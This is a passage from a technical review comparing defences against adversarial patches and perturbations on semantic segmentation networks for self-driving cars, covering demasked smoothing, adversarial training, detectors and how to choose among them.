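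The strong signals also show roughly where the patch is, so a defence could blank out that area and segment the frame again. When the researchers painted the poster white by hand, the score fell well below the threshold. An automatic version would have to find the patch's edges on its own. Even then, the detector would be a complete defence only for the scene around the poster, not for whatever the poster hides.

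### Masking, filling in and voting

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, guarantee protection against every patch up to a chosen size, anywhere in the image. Their method, demasked smoothing, works with any segmentation network without retraining it. It hides parts of the image, reconstructs them with an inpainting model (a second network, trained to fill gaps in pictures), and segments each reconstructed version. It counts as an added model because of the inpainting network. The method can either correct labels or only flag them.

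For correction, which Yatsura and colleagues call certified recovery, the defender divides the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch and makes five masked versions. Version 1 shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, version 2 shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the other three follow the same pattern. An inpainting model fills in the missing four fifths of each version. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can influence at most two of the five versions. If all five versions give a pixel the same label without the patch, at least three still give that label with it, so the majority vote cannot change. In general, if a patch can influence T versions, the defender needs at least 2T + 1 versions.

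In detection mode, each version of the image hides only one strip, and the strips overlap so that any possible patch is completely covered by at least one of them. The defence leaves the network's normal output unchanged. A pixel passes if its label is the same in the original image and in every version. If a patch changes the label of a pixel that would otherwise pass, the label differs in the version that hides the patch, and this raises an alert.

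Wider strips reduce the number of versions needed. For a patch 200 pixels wide in a Cityscapes frame, strips of the same width would have to move one pixel at a time, which takes 1,849 versions. Strips 400 pixels wide can move 201 pixels at a time, so ten versions are enough, but each strip leaves a larger gap to fill.

The table shows results on ADE20K, in per cent. BEiT-B and Swin-B are transformers. Certified recall is the share of each class's pixels guaranteed to be labelled correctly, averaged over the classes.

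| Mode and patch area | Network | Clean mIoU without defence | Clean mIoU with defence | Pixels certified and correct | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1% of image | BEiT-B | 53.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 | 32.6 |
| Detection, 1% of image | Swin-B | 48.1 | 48.1 | 61.4 | 29.1 |
| Detection, 1% of image | PSPNet | 44.4 | 44.4 | 60.6 | 26.4 |
| Recovery, 0.5% of image | BEiT-B | 53.1 | 24.9 | 46.2 | 13.0 |
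| Recovery, 0.5% of image | Swin-B | 48.1 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 11.7 |
| Recovery, 0.5% of image | PSPNet | 44.4 | 19.2 | 44.9 | 10.8 |

Recovery more than halves mIoU on clean images, because four fifths of each image the network processes has been filled in artificially. Detection doesn't change the labels, but on clean images it raises alerts at about 20% of all pixels even though their labels are correct. Both modes perform poorly on classes that cover little of the image. For BEiT-B in recovery mode, certified recall is 41% for classes that typically fill more than a fifth of the image, such as road and sky, and 13% over all classes. Some of this weakness on small classes is unavoidable, since a patch can cover a small object completely.

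Better inpainting would help. On 200 images with Swin, the certified share in recovery mode fell from 47% to 32% with an older inpainting model, and to 19% when the gaps were filled with black.

Yatsura and colleagues did not test street scenes, where patches can cover much more than 0.5% of the image. On a Cityscapes frame, 0.5% is a square of about 100 × 100 pixels, and even the smallest patch that Nesti's group tried covers 2.1%. A poster that fills 0.5% of the frame at 40 metres fills 2% at 20 metres and 8% at 10 metres. Two posters are harder still to defend against, because the defender then needs nine versions of the image, each with only a ninth of it visible.

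The method is also slow. Recovery requires running the inpainting model and the segmentation network five times each per frame. On 2,000 ADE20K images, recovery took 1.2 hours with five V100 graphics cards, or about 11 seconds of one card's time per image. Detection took about 18 seconds per image. Even without the inpainting, running ICNet five times per frame would reduce its speed from 19 frames per second to about 4.

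One advantage of recovery for a vehicle is that the car can check the guarantee even though it has no image of the scene without the poster. Removing a patch changes only one small region, so if all five versions give a pixel the same label in the camera frame, that label would also win without the poster. Detection allows no such check on a single frame.

### Newer patch defences

Since 2024, researchers seem to have published more new patch attacks on segmentation than defences against them. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) addresses transformers' weakness to patches with a network change that modifies their attention mechanism. Mo and colleagues report that their moving-target ensemble also resists patches.

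Much of the other work protects classifiers or object detectors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchGuard++, which uses a network whose features each depend on a small part of the image, then masks those features instead of the image. The network extracts features only once, which would avoid much of the computation that demasked smoothing needs. But a segmentation network needs to use a large part of the image to tell a road from a car park, so the idea may be hard to apply to segmentation.

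Another approach trains a separate network to find patches and remove them. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compared two such removers on vehicle detection in CARLA. Both removed patches with noisy patterns perfectly but missed one that resembled its surroundings. The manhole covers would be a natural test for any remover meant for road segmentation. *IPG* (2025), which concerns training on many different patches, still describes comprehensive protection against patches as elusive.

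### Protection against the other kind of attack

None of the patch tests on street scenes included an adversarially trained segmentation network, so whether such training helps against posters is an open question. There is little reason to expect much benefit, because training at 8/255 prepares a network for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and a patch can change a colour value by up to 255. The training might still make the network less sensitive to strong local patterns. Running a network of the PIR-AT type through Nesti's tests would answer the question with little effort.

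The largest radius that Fischer and colleagues certified on Cityscapes with randomised smoothing was 0.82. This is too small to cover even a one-pixel patch at full contrast, because changing a single colour value from 0 to full brightness is a perturbation of length 1. Filters are unlikely to do better, because EOT optimises the patch to keep working under noise and changes of scale, which remove fine detail much as a filter does.

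Patch defences are just as limited against perturbations spread over the whole frame. Demasked smoothing assumes that everything outside one small region is untouched, so its guarantee no longer applies when a perturbation reaches all five versions. The over-activation detector may do better, since HyperNeuron was designed to detect universal perturbations, but Rossolini's group tested their version only on patches.

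## Comparing the classes and choosing among them

Posters and faint perturbations call for different defences, and every defence lowers accuracy, takes extra time or requires retraining. A carmaker would therefore want an experiment that tests a defence from every class on the same segmentation network, under the same strong attacks, but nobody seems to have published one. The fullest comparison across the classes dates from 2020 and used steering networks rather than segmentation networks.

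### Four defences on three steering networks

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested five attacks and four defences on three networks that predict a steering angle from a 128 × 128 pixel camera image. The output is a single number between −1 and 1, so mIoU does not apply. An attack counted as successful if it shifted the angle by more than 0.3, enough to turn the car in a clearly wrong direction.

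One attack was a targeted, iterated FGSM. Another used an optimiser to find a small perturbation for each frame, and AdvGAN trained a generative network to produce perturbations. The optimiser and AdvGAN also had universal versions, with one pattern for all frames. On undefended networks, FGSM succeeded on 16% to 59% of frames and every other attack on more than 90%. The defences did as follows:

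- Adversarial training, a data change, lowered FGSM's success on one network from 59% to 39%. The other attacks still succeeded on about 90% of frames or more.
- Defensive distillation, a network change, lowered FGSM's success on the same network to about 10% at its best setting and also weakened the per-frame optimiser. It didn't help against AdvGAN or the universal patterns.
- A monitor outside the network watched for jumps in prediction time and graphics-card use, assuming that malware computes the attack on the car's own hardware. FGSM and the per-frame optimiser delayed each prediction by 0.04 to 0.24 seconds. Universal patterns caused almost no extra load.
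- Feature squeezing, used as a detector, caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean frames. A more sensitive threshold caught nearly all attacks but flagged 40% of clean frames.

Deng and colleagues conclude that no single defence is adequate and advise carmakers to deploy several together. They tested no combination, and their results support the advice only weakly. Adversarial training, distillation and the monitor help mainly against attacks computed frame by frame. The four defences together would depend on feature squeezing alone against a universal perturbation.

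The test also put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Deng's group added pre-made attacked images to the training set, whereas the usual method generates new attacks on the network at each training step. AdvGAN could also change a colour value by up to 0.3 of its range, or 76 brightness levels, and hardly anyone trains against perturbations that large. The test favoured feature squeezing by leaving out an existing attack that bypasses it. Deng's group considered that attack too slow to use on a moving car because it needed 20 to 30 seconds for one small image of a digit. However, an attacker who computes a universal perturbation before the drive doesn't face that time limit.

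### The nearest comparisons on segmentation

Xu and colleagues compare their DDC-AT defence with two multi-task networks and Bär's two redundant systems on Cityscapes, so the comparison covers all three classes of defence. The table shows PSPNet's mIoU (%) under white-box attacks. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for a small perturbation just large enough to change the prediction.

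| Defence | Class | Two-step attack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.2 | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Multi-task training (Mao) | Network | 30.3 | 37.6 | 17.3 |
| Multi-task training (Klingner) | Network | 38.4 | 40.6 | 26.3 |
| Teacher and students (Bär, 2019) | Added model | 41.6 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Three networks and a vote (Bär, 2020) | Added model | 47.9 | 56.8 | 44.5 |
| DDC-AT | Data | 50.2 | 57.2 | 50.8 |

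DDC-AT leads in every column, but I would not choose a defence from this table, and neither should a carmaker.

The two-step attack can move a colour value by only two thirds of the allowed budget. Under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, DDC-AT's mIoU fell to 0.01%. Nobody has run those attacks on the other four defences, so the true ranking of the five is unknown. The voting system also beat DDC-AT, 50.3% to 47.8%, in one of Xu's own tests, which used DeepLabv3 and two-step perturbations computed on another network.

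*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that transfers between segmentation networks and tests three defences from two classes against it on everyday photographs. Adversarial training weakened the attack slightly but left mIoU below 40%. Pruning, which removes part of the network, and adding random noise to the image lowered the score on clean images and barely changed the score under attack.

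None of three recent benchmarks compares the classes of defence against adversarial attacks on segmentation networks. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tests six defences on segmentation networks, but against backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences against adversarial patches, but only for object detection. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* collects results only for adversarially trained segmentation networks.

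Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rank several kinds of defence using expert judgement, without rerunning them. None of their four criteria measures how many labels stay correct under attack. Some of their scores also look wrong. For example, demasked smoothing gets full marks for real-time use, at 27 milliseconds per image, but in Yatsura's experiments it took about 11 seconds of GPU time per image to correct labels.

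### Why published scores do not line up

ℓ2 budgets can differ greatly between papers. Kapoor and colleagues tested their filter with an ℓ2 budget of 5,000 brightness levels, which is 19.6 when colour values run from 0 to 1. Massena's certificate covers an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, which is about 200 times smaller.

Testing defences against attacks of unequal strength distorts comparisons just as badly. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean input images, had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A later evaluation of the same defence lowered this to 51.13%, and the adaptive attack in *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83%. A carmaker who compared the original figure with another defence's result under a stronger attack could have picked DiffPure only because it had faced a weaker one.

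Even the baseline scores differ between studies. On clean Cityscapes images, an undefended PSPNet scored 74.6% mIoU in Xu's tests, 66.3% in Halmosi's, 60.6% in *SegTrans* and 59.2% in the EroSeg experiments. Differences in encoder, training and image size could all contribute. This 15-point spread is larger than most reported gains from defences.

Detection rates and mIoU need a conversion that nobody has agreed on. Suppose a detector catches a share d of attacked frames and flags a share f of clean ones. The network scores M on clean frames and A on attacked ones, and a flagged frame is worth F to the vehicle, because radar or lidar still gives it something to work with. The average scores are then

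clean frames: (1 − f) · M + f · F

attacked frames: (1 − d) · A + d · F

With M = 66.3, A = 0, d = 90%, f = 5% and an assumed F of 20, the system with the detector scores 64.0 on clean frames and 18.0 on attacked ones. Halmosi's best adversarially trained street network scored 31.2 and 20.3. The detector system therefore scores far higher on clean frames and slightly lower on attacked ones. If the vehicle has no useful fallback, F is zero and the detector system's score under attack also falls to zero. The detector would also have to maintain its 90% detection rate against an attacker who knows about it.

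### The classes side by side

The table splits a class into several rows where its defences differ too much to share one. The times come from different hardware and the scores from different experiments, so the table shows what kind of drawback each defence has but cannot be used to rank them.

| Class and defence | Retraining | Clean performance lost | Added time per frame | Strongest kind of test and result | Threat covered |
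|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: Wiener filter | No | 0.5 points of mIoU | Two Fourier transforms | 20-step attack that allowed for the filter; partial recovery | Faint perturbations |
| Data: randomised smoothing | On noisy images | 22 points of mIoU at the smallest radius | 76 to 230 seconds | Certificate, ℓ2 radius up to 0.82 | Extremely faint perturbations |
| Data: adversarial training | Yes | 35 points of mIoU on streets, under 1 on everyday photographs | None | Ten attacks at 8/255; 20% mIoU left on streets, 33% on photographs | Faint perturbations |
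| Network: extra task | Yes | None; gain of 1 to 4 points | None | 100-step attacks at ε = 4; gain of about 1 point | Faint perturbations, slightly |
| Network: Lipschitz limit | Yes | 13 points of mIoU or more | None; one run | Certificate, ℓ2 budget up to 0.17 | Extremely faint perturbations |
| Added model: detectors | Depends on the detector | Labels unchanged, but false alarms | Almost none to several network runs | Attacks that also tried to avoid the alarm | Strong perturbations or posters |
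| Added model: learned cleaners | Cleaner only | None in one street test | 0.2 to 1 second for small photographs | Random noise only, on streets | Unproven against attacks on streets |
| Added model: voting networks | Extra networks | Almost none | Two more network runs | Attacks that spared at least one network | Attackers without all the weights |
| Added model: demasked smoothing | No | 28 points of mIoU when correcting, none when flagging | 11 to 18 seconds | Certificate for one patch | One poster up to a set size |

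### Starting from the constraints

Four questions remove most of the options before any comparison of scores:

1. **Can the defender change the weights?** If not, adversarial training, extra tasks and Lipschitz limits are out. So is randomised smoothing in its usual form, because the network needs training on noise.
2. **How many milliseconds are free per frame?** A camera at 20 frames per second allows 50. ICNet took 33 in its inventors' tests, which leaves 17, less than another full run of the network. That rules out voting, feature squeezing and repeated crops unless the vehicle has more hardware.
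3. **Which attacker is likely?** Someone with a printer calls for a patch defence. Someone who can alter the camera stream calls for a defence against perturbations, and the developer should assume that this person may also have the weights.
4. **Can the vehicle use an alarm?** A detector is worth its false alarms only if the vehicle can slow down safely or rely on other sensors.

Deng's group recommend keeping the network secret, because perturbations made for one steering network succeeded on another only 4% of the time on average. Secrecy protects segmentation networks much less. *SegTrans* computed perturbations on an FCN and, with a budget of 8/255, cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes from 64.1% to 3.5%, while even ordinary PGD cut it to 19.8%.

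### A supplier with a frozen network

If a supplier is not allowed to retrain a finished ICNet and has 17 milliseconds to spare, the Wiener filter is the natural first candidate. Building it requires gradients from the network, so the supplier must be able to read the weights. If time remains, the supplier can apply non-local means after the filter, but would need to measure its speed on the vehicle's hardware. The autoencoder in *DAPAS* (2019) also cleans images without changing the segmentation network, but an attacker can compute gradients through it.

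If the vehicle can use an alarm, the supplier can add a detector that uses the class probabilities the network already produces. Against posters, the over-activation detector is the better choice if the software gives access to the network's internal signals. The supplier can't know the attack in advance, so the test should follow *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which trains a detector on one attack and tests it on all the others. The alarm threshold should be set using clean driving video.

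This package may stop an attacker who doesn't know about it, but there is no good evidence that it would stop one who does, and the supplier should tell the carmaker this. Authenticating the camera data, so that the vehicle rejects frames altered on the cable, would probably do more against an attacker who knows about the package than adding another filter.

### A developer who can retrain

A developer with the training data and the same 17 milliseconds should start with adversarial training, which uses none of that time. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) identify training only on attacked images as a key condition for any robustness in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. Results on everyday photographs suggest that a robust ImageNet encoder and a modern convolutional design should also help. Distance estimation is worth adding as a second task because the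 developer can discard its decoder before deployment.

The developer then has to decide how much accuracy on clean images to give up. The loss on street scenes so far, 35 points of mIoU, is probably more than a carmaker would accept.

No one has yet demonstrated a much smaller loss in a street network under strong attacks. If the new network's loss is too large, the developer is left with the supplier's options, but can also train a multi-task network for the edge-comparison detector.

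Adversarial training at 8/255 gives little reason to expect protection from posters, so this package should also include the over-activation detector. The final test should use SEA or the ten-attack protocol against the hardened network, attack the detector at the same time, and report results for pedestrians separately.

### When a combination is stronger than its parts

Combining defences helps most clearly when they cover different threats. For example, a hardened network and a poster detector may be strong against different attacks. A check against lidar adds distance measurements that an attacker who controls only the camera image cannot alter.

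Combining two detectors for the same threat mostly trades one kind of error for another. Suppose each catches 78% of attacks and flags 5% of clean frames, as Deng's feature squeezing does, and their errors are independent. Flagging a frame when either detector fires would catch about 95% of attacks but flag about 10% of clean frames, while requiring both to fire would flag only 0.25% of clean frames but catch about 61% of attacks.

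| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | Clean frames flagged | False alarms at 20 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 78% | 5% | One per second |
| Either of two detectors | 95% | 9.8% | About two per second |
| Both detectors | 61% | 0.25% | One every 20 seconds |

In practice, two detectors that read the same pixels are unlikely to be independent, since the same shadow can trigger both. An attacker who knows about both can also make them miss the same frame by including both suspicion scores in the attack's objective. If evading one detector also evades the other, the pair is no stronger than the better detector alone. *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, a 2017 paper by He, Wei and colleagues, describes the attack on feature squeezing that Deng's group left out.

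Likewise, the extra gain that Bär and colleagues got from combining two filters in series might largely disappear against an attacker who approximates the gradient through both.

Parts of a combined defence can also interfere with each other. A filter in front of an over-activation detector may weaken the signals that the detector relies on. It also changes the activations that clean images produce, so the defender has to set the alarm threshold again. Using two certified defences together doesn't necessarily certify the system against a combined attack, because an attacker who uses a poster and a perturbation together falls outside the guarantees of both demasked smoothing and randomised smoothing.
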